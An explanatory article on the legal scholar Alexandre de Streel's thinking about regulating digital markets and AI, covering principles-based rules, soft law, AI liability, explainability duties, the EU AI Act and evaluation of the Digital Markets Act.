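# Alexandre de Streel on how to regulate digital technology and AI

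## The principles de Streel set out by 2019

Alexandre de Streel is professor of European law at the University of Namur, in Belgium, and academic director of the digital research programme at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. He writes on the regulation of telecoms, online platforms and data, on competition policy in those markets, and on the legal questions AI raises. Since the 2010s he has argued that the EU should pass short laws that state principles, and leave the detail to independent authorities, guidance and codes.

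He has spent much of his career working with the people who make and apply such laws. CERRE's profile, *Alexandre de Streel*, lists earlier work for the Belgian Deputy Prime Minister, Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU and the European Commission, which he also advised as chair of its expert group on the online platform economy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's biography, *Alexandre de Streel*, lists him as a member of the decision panel at the Belgian Competition Authority. In April 2019 he wrote *The future of the Digital Single Market* for a meeting of the D9+, a group of digital ministers from EU member states. It included recommendations on regulating in uncertain environments, the theme of the white paper he published that September.

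### CERRE and its funders

CERRE was founded in 2010. Its members are companies, public institutions, regulators and academic centres. They can suggest research projects, join steering committees and comment on drafts, according to *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies* (2026), a CERRE brochure for prospective members. Membership fees made up 46% of revenue in 2024. CERRE's other income is contributions to research projects, which it accepts from companies and public institutions but not from regulators.

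Some of the firms that EU digital law binds help pay for research on what that law should be. CERRE's papers list the members that gave "support and/or input". Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are listed in de Streel and Meyers's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) and in Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli's *Charting a European Path to Competitiveness* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft are also listed in Meyers and de Streel's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026). Facebook gave support or input to the event behind de Streel and Ledger's *New ways of oversight for the digital economy* (2021).

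In reply, CERRE points to its independence policy. Regulators and companies have equal representation and rights in its governance. Sponsors may comment on a draft, and the authors must consider the comments but may reject them. Sponsors and academics communicate only through CERRE's staff. A senior academic reviews each piece of research, and steering committees usually include members whose interests conflict with each other.

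Those safeguards protect an author's conclusions better than they protect the choice of questions, because CERRE consults its members on the research programme, though its academic leadership and director general make the final decision. Flexible law also tends to suit large technology companies, which can afford the lawyers to deal with it. But de Streel's conclusions are not always ones that such companies would want. He raised the idea of an EU regulator for them in 2019, and Meyers and de Streel warn that calls for deregulation deserve critical assessment when large incumbents make them and smaller, younger firms object.

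### A principle and a detailed rule

Suppose a city wants tenants to be warm in winter. It could require landlords to keep every flat adequately heated, or it could require that radiators keep every living room at 20 °C between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. from October to April.

The sentence about adequate heating is a principles-based rule, which states the duty in general terms and leaves landlords and inspectors to work out how to meet it. The sentence about radiators is a detailed rule, which prescribes specific conduct, technical features or thresholds. Anyone with a thermometer and a clock can check compliance with it. But a flat with underfloor heating breaks the detailed rule, however warm the flat is, because the drafters were thinking of radiators. The principle allows underfloor heating, but a landlord who heats to 18 °C cannot know whether that is adequate until an inspector or a court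 decides.

De Streel already favoured principles before the white paper, which cites as a forerunner a report he wrote with Pierre Larouche, then professor of competition law at Tilburg University. *An Integrated Regulatory Framework for Digital Networks and Services* (2016) responded to a review of EU digital law that the Commission had launched in May 2015. At the time, three sets of EU rules covered electronic communications, audiovisual media and other online services. A viewer could watch heavily regulated broadcasts, lightly regulated on-demand video and unregulated content on the same screen. De Streel and Larouche wanted to replace these rules with one framework for networks and another for all digital services. They argued for technology neutrality, which means treating services that do the same job alike, whatever technology they use.

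The report also contains an early version of the division of labour that de Streel still defends, which he and Larouche called the "decision chain model". EU legislation sets the main principles and national law implements them. The Commission and networks of national regulators then refine the principles, and each national regulator applies them to individual firms. They argued that the model suits an industry whose technology changes unpredictably, because the legislature need not foresee much. Because the model also gives regulators a great deal of discretion, they insisted that regulators have money and expertise, be independent of both industry and politicians, follow fair procedures and be accountable.

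De Streel and Larouche drew their most contestable conclusion from proportionality, the requirement that a rule burden people and firms no more than necessary to achieve its aim. New rules for a digital service had to address a clearly identified market failure that general law, such as competition or consumer law, could not remedy. In 2016, they judged that rules specific to online platforms did not meet this test. Google, Expedia and Uber had little in common beyond connecting users with one another, and concentration could benefit users because a platform grows more useful as more people join it. The leading platforms were also still competing for the central position in the digital economy. De Streel and Larouche recommended no platform-specific rules "at this stage" and advised reviewing the question in some years.

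Six years later the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on the largest platforms. That does not prove the 2016 judgement wrong, but it does show how much the judgement depended on the caveat "at this stage". CERRE members helped to fund the report, which grew out of three closed seminars with some 20 senior people, mostly from member firms and regulators. Internet companies had an obvious interest in the conclusion on platforms, but the seminars also included telecom operators, whose services increasingly competed with theirs.

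### Why fast markets favour principles

De Streel alone wrote *Smart rules & institutions* (2019), an eight-page white paper for the think tank CERRE. It also opens *Ambitions for Europe 2024* (2019), CERRE's larger dossier for the incoming EU leadership. CERRE (2019) gives the publication date as 24 September 2019, although the file's web address contains "2020".

De Streel prefers principles to detailed rules because technologies and business models change quickly and disruptive innovations are hard to anticipate. Legislation changes more slowly, and he thinks the lag has grown. A detailed rule therefore begins to miss its objective over time, and may even stifle innovation. A principle adapts more easily, provided that it is clear enough to act on, and he insists that clarity does not require detail. A principle can also apply across sectors and technologies, which reduces the risk that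 the law favours one over another. He accepts rules for a single sector or technology where it raises particular challenges, an exception that matters for the later AI Act.

De Streel's model is the e-Commerce Directive, the EU's 2000 law on online services. It lets providers work under the law of the member state where they are established, requires them to give customers some basic information, and limits the liability of intermediaries. The directive is short, and he observes that it "has remained robust" through nearly 20 years of dramatic technical change.

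Survival is weak evidence that a law works well, though. De Streel and Larouche had themselves noted that the directive required no dedicated regulator, because it contained few specific obligations. That makes it an odd model for a scheme in which independent authorities give the principles their meaning. And when illegal and harmful content became a problem, several codes of conduct were drawn up to deal with it, as the white paper reports. A short law with few obligations can evidently outlast several generations of technology, but this one example doesn't show whether a short law with heavy duties would do the same.

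### Soft law and the return of detail

De Streel concedes that principles can leave firms less certain of what the law requires, which may raise costs and make the rules less effective. His remedy is soft law, meaning guidelines, recommendations and codes that are not legally binding. In the heating example, the city's housing office would publish a note saying that 19 °C will normally count as adequate. The office can change its note far more easily than the council can amend the ordinance.

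Public authorities write some of this soft law. De Streel cites the Commission's many guidelines on competition law, which draw on its past cases, and its guidance on consumer law. Other soft law comes from co-regulation, in which the regulated firms and other interested parties draw up rules or codes under a public authority's supervision. He finds co-regulation most useful when firms know much more than the regulator does, or when a problem is so new that the authorities are unsure of the best remedy.

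De Streel sets two conditions for such codes to be effective and legitimate. They must reflect the interests of all stakeholders, not only the most powerful ("self-regulation should not be self-serving"), and the stakeholders and public authorities must monitor their implementation closely and regularly. These conditions are sensible, but he does not say who decides whether a code has met them or what should happen if it hasn't. An authority that turns to a code because the firms know more than it does will also struggle to monitor whether they are following it.

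The white paper gives some reason to doubt that soft law can restore certainty without bringing the detailed rules back. De Streel remarks there that most codes of conduct create new obligations that go further than existing legislation, rather than just clarifying principles.

Seven years later, his own answer had become fairly gloomy. Meyers and de Streel find that regulators' guidance in the digital field is often "extremely detailed and complex, and unduly risk-averse". Each authority tends to focus on its own concern, such as data protection, and disregard other policy aims. Firms then treat the guidance as the only sure way to comply, and some regulators tacitly do the same. Their example is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission has indicated that developers who do not adhere to it may face more intrusive scrutiny. They call the result "prescriptive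 regulation through the back door". In the city example, inspectors would mainly visit landlords who had departed from the 19 °C note. Every prudent landlord would then set the thermostat to 19, even though the ordinance still required only that they heat "adequately".

Meyers and de Streel attribute much of this to regulators' incentives. People blame a regulator for approving a practice that later causes harm, but not for a product that a firm never launched. They want guidance to serve as a safe harbour, which firms can rely on while remaining free to comply in other ways. That would help, but probably only in part. A small company with few legal staff will still choose the approach the authority has already approved, because it would have to justify any other.

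Timing probably matters too. The competition guidelines that de Streel praised in 2019 condensed years of decisions, but drafters of guidance on a new law have none to draw on. They must imagine the cases, and cautious drafters will imagine many. Meyers and de Streel base their diagnosis on the AI code and general observation, and do not measure how firms use guidance. Still, the diagnosis carries some weight because de Streel has every reason to want soft law to succeed. On this evidence, soft law provides certainty, but mainly to firms that treat it as a detailed rule. Its remaining advantage is that an authority can revise it without waiting for the legislature.

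### Experiments, data and code

De Streel also wants authorities and judges to experiment when they apply the rules. He borrows from NESTA, a British innovation foundation that called for trial and error in new areas instead of definitive rules from the start. He also borrows two tools suggested by the economist Jean Tirole. The first is the business review letter, in which an authority gives a firm limited legal certainty about a practice, subject to conditions. The second is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test new products under adapted rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs a sandbox in which financial businesses try out new propositions on real consumers with the regulator's help.

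De Streel calls low predictability during the experiment "the transient price to pay" for finding the best remedy. But his case for principles rests on markets that keep changing, where one experiment may follow another and the low predictability may not be transient. In 2016 he and Larouche had made predictability a principle in its own right, because investors in networks commit money for long periods. They accepted some regulatory risk, but no more than comparable investments carry. The white paper sets no such standard for how much uncertainty an experiment may impose, or for how long.

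De Streel is more hopeful about regulators' use of technology. Cheap data can help an authority supervise firms and help customers choose between them. He takes this idea from a memo that a group of French regulators adopted in July 2019. Financial regulators were exploring AI to simplify reporting and detect violations. De Streel adds that an authority that uses AI will understand it better when regulating it.

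He then turns to "compliance by design", where engineers build the legal requirement into the technology itself. His examples are the duty of privacy by design in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions hold. The GDPR duty is still a principle, because it requires "appropriate" measures and leaves the design to the firm, whereas a smart contract executes exactly what its programmer wrote and so is about as detailed as a rule can get. De Streel asks policymakers to consider writing future regulation as code, but does not discuss how to do this for a principle that depends on judgement.

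### One rulebook and perhaps one regulator

The last part of the white paper concerns who should make and enforce the rules. De Streel weighs differing political preferences, which favour national or local decisions, against the gains from a single market and effects that cross borders, which favour the EU. For digital services he thinks the case for the EU is stronger, since users can reach a foreign service with one click and some firms have a turnover larger than the GDP of some member states. At the least, he thinks a firm should face only the rules of its home country. Ideally, the EU should harmonise the rules.

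Enforcement had not kept up. National authorities and courts still applied most EU digital law, with the notable exception of competition law, and networks of national regulators tried to keep their decisions consistent. De Streel asked the next Commission to assess whether those networks did enough. He suggested that an EU regulator for the digital sector, like the US Federal Trade Commission, "may be appropriate", and he pointed to banking, where the European Central Bank already supervised the significant banks. In 2016 he and Larouche had relied on home-country control and stronger networks of national authorities, so suggesting an EU regulator was a step towards central enforcement. It later led to a proposal for a European Digital Agency.

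## Explainability, liability and the AI Act, 2020 to 2024

After the white paper, de Streel applied his principles to AI, starting with what people can learn about decisions software makes about them. De Streel and Lognoul warn in *Expliquer l'inexplicable ou le droit domptant l'intelligence artificielle* that if a bank's loan officers used to refuse people because of their skin colour, a model trained on the bank's past lending will copy that illegal bias. Because the model is opaque, refused applicants will struggle to challenge its decisions, and judges will struggle to review them.

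### Explaining a refused loan

In *Explaining the Black Box* (2020), de Streel, Bibal and two colleagues asked which explanations European law already required. The team, two lawyers and two computer scientists at Namur, found the requirements spread across several laws.

The main explainability rule is in the GDPR. It applies when a firm uses personal data to make a fully automated decision that has legal or other significant effects on someone. The firm must tell the person beforehand that the decision is automated, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The person can ask for this information again later and can contest the decision. The GDPR's articles do not explicitly require firms to explain an individual decision, although a recital, which guides interpretation, mentions such a duty.

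Other duties are narrower. Online marketplaces must tell consumers the main parameters that determine how offers are ranked, and platforms must give their business users similar information. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must describe their strategies and systems to the financial regulator if it asks. The authors sorted these duties into four levels.

| Level | What the firm must explain | Where the authors found it |
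|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main features behind a result and their relative importance | Consumer and platform rules on rankings |
| 2 | Every feature the model used | GDPR guidelines ("the criteria relied on") |
| 3 | How the model combined the features | GDPR guidelines ("the rationale behind" the decision) |
| 4 | The whole model | Financial rules on algorithmic trading |

Levels 2 and 3 both come from one sentence in guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities. They wrote it to clarify "meaningful information", and let firms give either the rationale or the criteria as if the two were interchangeable, though each requires different work from a programmer. The bank could list income, debts and length of employment as its criteria without revealing that high debts outweigh a good salary. De Streel had relied on soft law to make principles certain, but here it left the principle almost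 as vague as before.

The choice of level can exclude some kinds of model. Most models can meet level 1, including "black boxes" whose mathematics people cannot easily follow. Only some simpler models can meet level 4, so a legislature that demands it may force firms to give up accuracy.

De Streel and colleagues conclude that the law often ties the depth of the explanation to the decision's impact, and they want lawmakers to keep doing so, subject to proportionality. Their table supports this link only loosely. The strictest duty falls on trading firms, which report to an expert regulator and not to customers, so the depth required may depend as much on who receives the explanation as on the size of the risk. The trading rule also covers descriptions of strategies and parameters, which is arguably less than the whole model.

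De Streel and his co-authors advised the EU to work with computer scientists and industry to clarify existing legal duties before adding new ones. They wrote the paper for an event supported by Facebook and Microsoft, which had an interest in that advice. The advice was still reasonable, because the authorities' guidelines had failed to distinguish between two levels.

### Strict liability and its price

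In March 2021 de Streel published *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* with Miriam Buiten, a law and economics scholar at St. Gallen, and Martin Peitz, an economist at Mannheim. Google and Vodafone supported the project. The paper compares two ways of deciding who pays for harm. Under fault-based liability, victims must prove that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it was careful.

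EU law already made producers strictly liable for defective products. Most member states held operators, the report's term for people who own or use a product, liable only if they were at fault.

The economic case for strict liability rests largely on what courts can know. In the report's example, an AI system built with the right amount of care has a 1% chance of causing €1 million of harm, but a careless firm lets the chance rise to 5%. Under strict liability the firm pays the full €1 million if the accident happens. Under an idealised fault rule it pays only for the risk its carelessness added:

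(5% − 1%) / 5% × €1 million = €800,000

Both rules make the firm equally careful. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *p\** the chance with the right amount of care, *X* the harm, and *C* the cost of precautions, which rises as *p* falls. Under strict liability the firm minimises *pX + C*, and under the fault rule it minimises *(p − p\*)X + C*. The two sums differ by *p\*X*, which the firm cannot change, so it chooses the same *p* in both cases.

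However, a court must know both probabilities to apply the fault rule, and it often won't know them for a new AI system. Under strict liability, it needs to know only the damage. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer strict liability where failures are rare and hurt many people at once, as when hackers get past an AI system that guards personal data. Strict liability also discourages activities that remain dangerous however much care people take.

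The case against strict liability starts from the same *p\*X*. In the example, a perfectly careful firm expects to pay €10,000 under strict liability and nothing under the fault rule. That may keep a useful product off the market, because the maker of a safer car has to pay for all the remaining harm but receives nothing from the pedestrians who benefit. Victims also have less reason to be careful if someone else always pays. A start-up may go bankrupt after one accident, and compulsory insurance solves that problem but weakens the firm's incentive to prevent harm. But liability can also promote innovation by rewarding safer designs and making customers more willing to buy them.

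Strict liability works less well when an accident depends on several firms. Suppose one firm makes a self-driving car's sensors and another its software. If either is careless, the chance of a €1 million accident is 5%. If both are careful, it is 3%, which reduces expected harm by €20,000. If care costs the sensor maker €12,000 and the software firm €4,000, both should take it. But if they split any damages equally, the sensor maker saves only €10,000 by being careful, less than the care costs, so it won't take it. The report proposes charging each careless firm for the whole added risk, which comes to €400,000 each after an accident. That restores the incentive, but the court again has to know the probabilities.

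Economic analysis does not establish which effect is larger, so the recommendations are cautious. The authors would clarify that software is a product and consider making producers liable for failing to supply safety updates. They would judge whether a system is defective by the failure rate of all systems running the same software. A self-driving car may miss a white truck that any human would have seen and still crash less often than human drivers do. The authors would ease the standard of proof for victims and give them access to the producer's evidence, but would not reverse the burden of proof.

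Buiten and colleagues would consider strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or applications. In October 2020, the European Parliament had proposed an EU-wide list of high-risk AI systems whose operators would be strictly liable. Buiten and colleagues doubted that such a list would work, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They noted that someone would have to assess the risk of each use of a general-purpose device. They wanted liability rules to be principles-based, technology-neutral and partly reactive, so that lawmakers could learn from experience first. These principles are close to those of 2019, though strict liability is itself a short and general rule, and here they object that it would be too blunt.

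The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 and published its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) alongside it. The proposal kept liability based on fault and would have helped victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which treats software as a product. Producers of AI therefore face strict liability for defects across the EU, while national law still governs most claims against the banks, hospitals and drivers that use it.

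### From the AI Act's duties to a technical standard

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month after the liability report. De Streel told AFP that the text set "a relatively open framework" and that everything would depend on its interpretation (CERRE, 2021). CERRE's website lists no later paper by him with AI in the title, though he and Meyers discussed the Act in 2026 within a wider argument about EU regulation.

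The final Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) describes its four tiers. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry basic transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems carry almost none. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. These are either part of products that EU safety law already covers or intended for sensitive uses that the Act lists, in areas such as education, law enforcement and migration.

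The bank's credit model is on that list. The 2021 proposal already included credit-risk assessment because it can deprive people of loans, as the Notaries of Europe noted in *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Before selling the model, its developer must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Controlling data quality includes looking for biases that could lead to discrimination. The model must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. These requirements are mostly principles, and the Act does not specify which groups the developer should compare or how large a gap in refusal rates is acceptable.

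Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft them at the Commission's request, and industry experts do much of the work. A standard for the bias duty might name the tests to run and the records to keep. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a model that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, so it acts as a safe harbour. The developer of a credit model checks compliance itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to inspect the model first, though the authorities can investigate later. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

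Article 86 of the Act also gives people, such as the refused applicant, a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human approved it. This right resembles level 1 of the 2020 scale, but it is still a principle, and someone will have to decide what counts as a main element.

Ojanen objects that this arrangement lets private bodies make decisions that belong to politics. How much worse a model may treat one group than another is a question of fairness, but an engineering committee can settle it in technical language with little public scrutiny. Firms could also capture the process. De Streel insisted in 2019 that codes must reflect the interests of all stakeholders, and the same condition should apply to standards, which carry more legal weight. A consumer group that cannot afford to send an expert to years of committee meetings will have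 little say over the bias test.

### Would more detail have helped?

The EU wrote more detailed duties into the DMA to try to make the law more certain and easier to apply. De Streel coordinated CERRE's *Recommendations for the Effective and Proportionate DMA Implementation* (2022), which drew on eight issue papers and lists many points that still needed clarifying. Gatekeepers must let users choose a default browser at "first use", which could mean only once or once on every new device. They must open their messaging services to competitors, but perhaps only for users in the EU. They must disclose advertising "metrics", a word the DMA does not define.

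The recommended remedy is similar to the one de Streel favours for principles. Gatekeepers, which know their products best, would design the changes with the businesses that depend on them, under the Commission's supervision. The Commission would settle questions case by case and write guidelines based on its answers once it had enough experience. The principle of proportionality would limit what it could demand and guide how it weighed openness against privacy and security.

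CERRE also recommended letting the Commission "stop the clock" on a deadline while it clarified a duty, provided the gatekeeper cooperated in good faith. The project's supporters included Apple, Google and Meta, which would gain from such pauses, and Spotify and DuckDuckGo, which would have to wait longer for the changes.

The DMA's detail did help, because detailed rules leave smaller questions open. The DMA clearly requires a gatekeeper to offer a choice of browser, and the argument is about when and where. The AI Act requires a credit model to be suitably accurate, so people can still disagree about how accurate it has to be. Even so, the DMA left more small questions open than its drafters presumably hoped.

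### The models that did not fit

The 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended purpose, which created a problem for general-purpose models that interpretation could not solve. The kind of model behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can write a poem, summarise a medical file or assess a borrower, so its developer cannot name a single purpose or place it in a single risk tier.

The EU responded by adding separate duties for the models themselves. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Unless the model is open-source, they must also document it and give instructions to the firms that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations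 a second would take about 12 days to do that many. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties.

The threshold is a detailed rule that developers can apply with simple arithmetic, but it measures computation rather than danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation.

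France, Germany and Italy initially opposed separate tiers for these models, arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. Ojanen, who analysed nine policy documents on the Act, concludes that the tiers helped it to last, as did its broad definition of AI. The tiers departed from technology neutrality, but in Ojanen's view the Act would have been badly out of date without them.

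Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, draws a more radical lesson in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). He argues that nobody can write rules that will survive unpredictable technology, and that the late addition of a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act proves it. He wants lawmakers to plan for constant revision. He scored eight EU digital laws on 14 features that help a law adapt, and found many monitoring and review clauses but little that compels anyone to act on them. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. However, he only counts features of legal texts, and this does not show that laws with more of them work better. He also writes, mistakenly, that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but not remove them. Article 7(3) allows removal when a use no longer poses significant risks.

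Schrepel's remedy is closer to de Streel's position than his title suggests. He would keep fundamental principles in legislation and move thresholds and methods into rules that the Commission can revise quickly. De Streel and Larouche proposed a similar division in 2016. De Streel's 2019 position also allowed rules for a single technology that raises particular challenges, as general-purpose models do.

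Still, the episode exposes a gap in the 2019 argument. De Streel expected detailed rules to age and principles to adapt. The AI Act's general requirements on accuracy, data and oversight did survive ChatGPT, but the decision about whom they should bind did not, and every law has to make that decision, however general its duties. Guidance could not have fixed this, because soft law cannot impose binding duties on developers whom the law leaves out. The liability report's sector-by-sector approach would not have been enough either. It would cover a bank that uses a general-purpose model to assess borrowers, but not necessarily the company that trained the model.

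The EU could fix the Act by adding new duties because it was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. Had it already been law, this would have required another full legislative procedure. Letting the Commission decide whom a law covers would be faster, but Ojanen already worries about repeated amendments without parliamentary debate. Whom to regulate is also among the most political choices in any law, and de Streel's own division of labour leaves such choices to the legislature.

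## Evidence and independent enforcement, 2025 to early 2026

Since 2025, much of de Streel's work has concerned who should look for a law's gaps and side effects, and how. These usually emerge only once the law applies, although the AI Act had its first real test while still in draft.

De Streel uses the term evidence-based regulation to mean a cycle. Before proposing a law, the Commission publishes an impact assessment covering the problem, the options and their likely effects. Some years after the law starts to apply, evaluators check whether it had those effects (an ex post evaluation), and the legislature corrects the law if it did not. De Streel borrows the OECD's slogan that "adapt-and-learn" should replace "regulate and forget".

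### What the Commission predicted

In *Better Law-making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025) examined the impact assessments for the GDPR, the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online content. They asked which effects the Commission had demonstrated and which it had assumed. For the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, they could also compare predictions with later research. Marco Bassini and Mariateresa Maggiolino, both legal scholars, analysed the three assessments. De Streel wrote the part on ex post evaluation, and all three wrote the recommendations.

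The clearest miss concerns data protection officers, who oversee how an organisation handles personal data. In 2012 the Commission estimated what it would cost large companies to appoint one. It counted 40,000 companies with more than 250 employees, assumed that 90% already had someone doing similar work, and priced a new officer at €80,000 a year:

10% × 40,000 × €80,000 = €320 million a year

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2019. Some had no legal duty to appoint one but wanted to reassure customers or keep up with competitors.

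That gap cannot be converted directly into a cost, because the 500,000 include public authorities and an officer can work part-time or serve several organisations. The legislature also dropped the 250-employee threshold after the Commission made its estimate. Bassini and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR changed a lot during negotiation. They want the Parliament and the Council to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments, as the EU institutions agreed to do in 2016.

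The Commission expected a single law to save about €2.2 billion in administrative costs, but it did not count what firms would lose by collecting and sharing less data. It also did not foresee that compliance would burden small firms more than large platforms, which can absorb the cost and obtain users' consent more easily.

The DSA and the DMA were too new to judge by their results, so the study tests the Commission's reasoning. The Commission expected the DSA to increase trust, which would raise demand for online services and so create jobs and growth. It estimated the growth with an input-output model, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. Such a model can show how extra demand spreads through an economy, but the Commission had to assume the extra demand, as it acknowledged in an annex.

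For the DMA, the Commission assumed that gatekeepers would spend less on buying companies and more on research. It also assumed that more competition brings more innovation, which economists still dispute. It relied on past antitrust cases to show that certain practices are harmful, although the same conduct can have different effects in another market.

The authors conclude that the Commission convincingly explains its values and the problems it wants to solve, but is much weaker on economic effects. Its predictions for the DSA and the DMA therefore lacked support, though they may still come true. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all gatekeepers under the DMA, supported the original report by Bassini and colleagues, as did two Irish regulators. Many of the omissions it lists are costs to business, which suits those companies. But anyone can check the arithmetic on data protection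 officers, and the Commission itself admitted the assumption about demand.

### Evaluating a law once it applies

De Streel's own section starts from the Commission's guidelines, which set five tests for an existing law:

- **Effectiveness:** whether it met its objectives, and what unintended effects it had.
- **Efficiency:** whether its costs are proportionate to its benefits.
- **Relevance:** whether it still addresses current needs.
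- **Coherence:** whether its parts fit together and fit with other laws.
- **EU added value:** whether it achieved more than member states could have achieved alone.

Evaluators should also ask why things changed and, if possible, how much of the change the law caused.

By early 2025 the Commission had evaluated only one of the three laws, the GDPR, in 2020 and 2024. Both reports were fairly positive, concluding that people had more control over their data and that firms benefited from common rules, though national authorities still applied the rules unevenly. De Streel regards the reports as qualitative accounts of how implementation had begun. He objects that they hardly covered effectiveness or efficiency and did not discuss research on how the GDPR affects innovation, especially by start-ups.

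He wants the preparation to begin as soon as a law enters into force. The Commission should define the objectives precisely, choose indicators and start collecting data. Evaluators could then check firms' compliance reports against information from users, regulators, academics and, if necessary, surveys. AI tools could help with the analysis. The study recommends giving orders of magnitude where exact figures would mislead.

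De Streel's demand for precise objectives is compatible with his preference for general rules. A city, for example, can let landlords choose how to heat their flats and still decide what temperature its evaluators will count as warm. The risk is that inspectors start enforcing that temperature, much as regulators and firms came to treat guidance as binding.

De Streel doubts that the Commission should evaluate laws it also enforces, such as the DMA and part of the DSA. It often hires consultants to help prepare evaluations, but they depend on it for future contracts. He would prefer the European Court of Auditors to do the evaluations. The Court is an independent institution that mainly audits EU finances but sometimes examines whether policies work. It would need to gain expertise in technology and avoid a box-ticking approach. A panel of independent experts, appointed by the Parliament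 and the Council, could do the evaluations instead or assist the Court.

The Commission checks its own impact assessments and evaluations through its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, set up in 2015. De Streel and Meyers consider the board credible because it has criticised politically important proposals. It twice rejected the impact assessment for a law on human rights and environmental harm in companies' supply chains, but the Commission went ahead with the proposal. The board has the resources to review only a small fraction of ex post evaluations. The Commission provides the board's secretariat, and several members come from the Commission and return there afterwards. De Streel and Meyers propose publishing draft assessments for comment before the board reviews them. That would expose weak assumptions, although the outsiders with the best data will often be the firms with the most at stake.

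### Testing the links from rule to benefit

The study recommends above all that every impact assessment set out a causal chain in which a rule creates incentives, the incentives change how firms and their customers behave, and the new behaviour benefits users. The Commission should say which links it has evidence for and which are only correlations. Evaluators should later test each link against market data, and the legislature should amend the law if a link fails.

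The DMA's browser choice screen shows what this involves. Gatekeepers must offer people a list of browsers so that they do not simply keep the one already installed. Some people should then choose a competing browser. With more users, its maker can afford to improve it, and the gatekeeper has to improve its own to keep up. People should then have better browsers, or at least ones they prefer.

In *DMA@2*, de Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of indicator for such a chain. Output indicators measure how people respond to the new opportunity, such as how many choose another browser. Outcome indicators measure what follows in the market, such as changes in market shares, prices and quality.

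Suppose that competing browsers' share rises from 10% to 14% in the EU after the screen appears, and from 10% to 11% in similar countries without one. The estimated effect of the screen is then:

(14% − 10%) − (11% − 10%) = 3 percentage points

This holds only if nothing else changed in the EU that did not also change elsewhere. Such comparisons are possible because, as de Streel and his co-authors point out, the DMA's duties are unique to the EU. Academics have begun to study these duties.

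Even a reliable 3-point difference would not prove that anyone is better off, because people may have picked a browser at random to get rid of the screen. Conversely, if rivals gain nothing because the gatekeeper improved its browser in time, the rule has worked. The authors therefore refuse to treat output indicators as targets that a gatekeeper must hit.

The step at which a chain fails also matters. If few people see the screen, the Commission has an enforcement problem. If people see it and ignore it, the design may be at fault, or they may like the browser they have. If many switch but browsers get no better, the duty may not be worth the burden it imposes.

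The data are poor. Some companies have published figures on how choice screens increased the use of alternative browsers and search engines, but one academic study is more doubtful. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, described the new choices people had but not how they responded to them. Studies for CCIA, a technology trade association, mainly covered costs, and one estimated business users' lost revenue at between €8.5 billion and €114 billion. A consumer survey for CCIA appears to have given respondents only negative answers to choose from.

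Gatekeepers hold the best data, but some told the researchers that collecting or providing it was not their job. De Streel and his co-authors therefore want the Commission to require gatekeepers to report a fixed list of output indicators. Amazon, Apple and Google supported the project, so several of its backers may well have disliked this recommendation.

De Streel, Monti and Feasey first published the evaluation chapter in February 2026 as *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact*. They thought it unrealistic to have a proper evaluation framework ready before the Commission's first review, due that May, and proposed having one ready for the next review in 2029. On 28 April the Commission concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and had opened new opportunities for businesses (European Commission, *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, 2026). That may be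 true, but the assessment was not independent, because the Commission is the DMA's only enforcer.

The DMA already requires large messaging services to work with competing ones, and the Commission had to consider extending this duty to social networks. Another chapter of *DMA@2* uses causal reasoning to advise against the extension. Many people already use several networks, which makes it easier for new ones to attract users. If people could reach everyone from the largest network, they would have less reason to join a smaller one, so the duty might strengthen the largest network instead of weakening it.

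### Persuasion first, sanctions later

De Streel wrote *DMA@1* with Richard Feasey, a former public policy director at Vodafone, and Giorgio Monti, professor of competition law at Tilburg. They interviewed participants about the DMA's first year and found that the law had already produced some results, but that few of its duties were self-enforcing (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2025).

Gatekeepers were sometimes unsure what would satisfy the Commission, which was sometimes reluctant to confirm that a proposed measure was good enough. Gatekeepers could ask for a formal decision specifying what they had to do, but to the authors' knowledge none had. Gatekeepers and the businesses that depend on them rarely met, so the Commission passed messages between them. These problems led to mistrust and delay.

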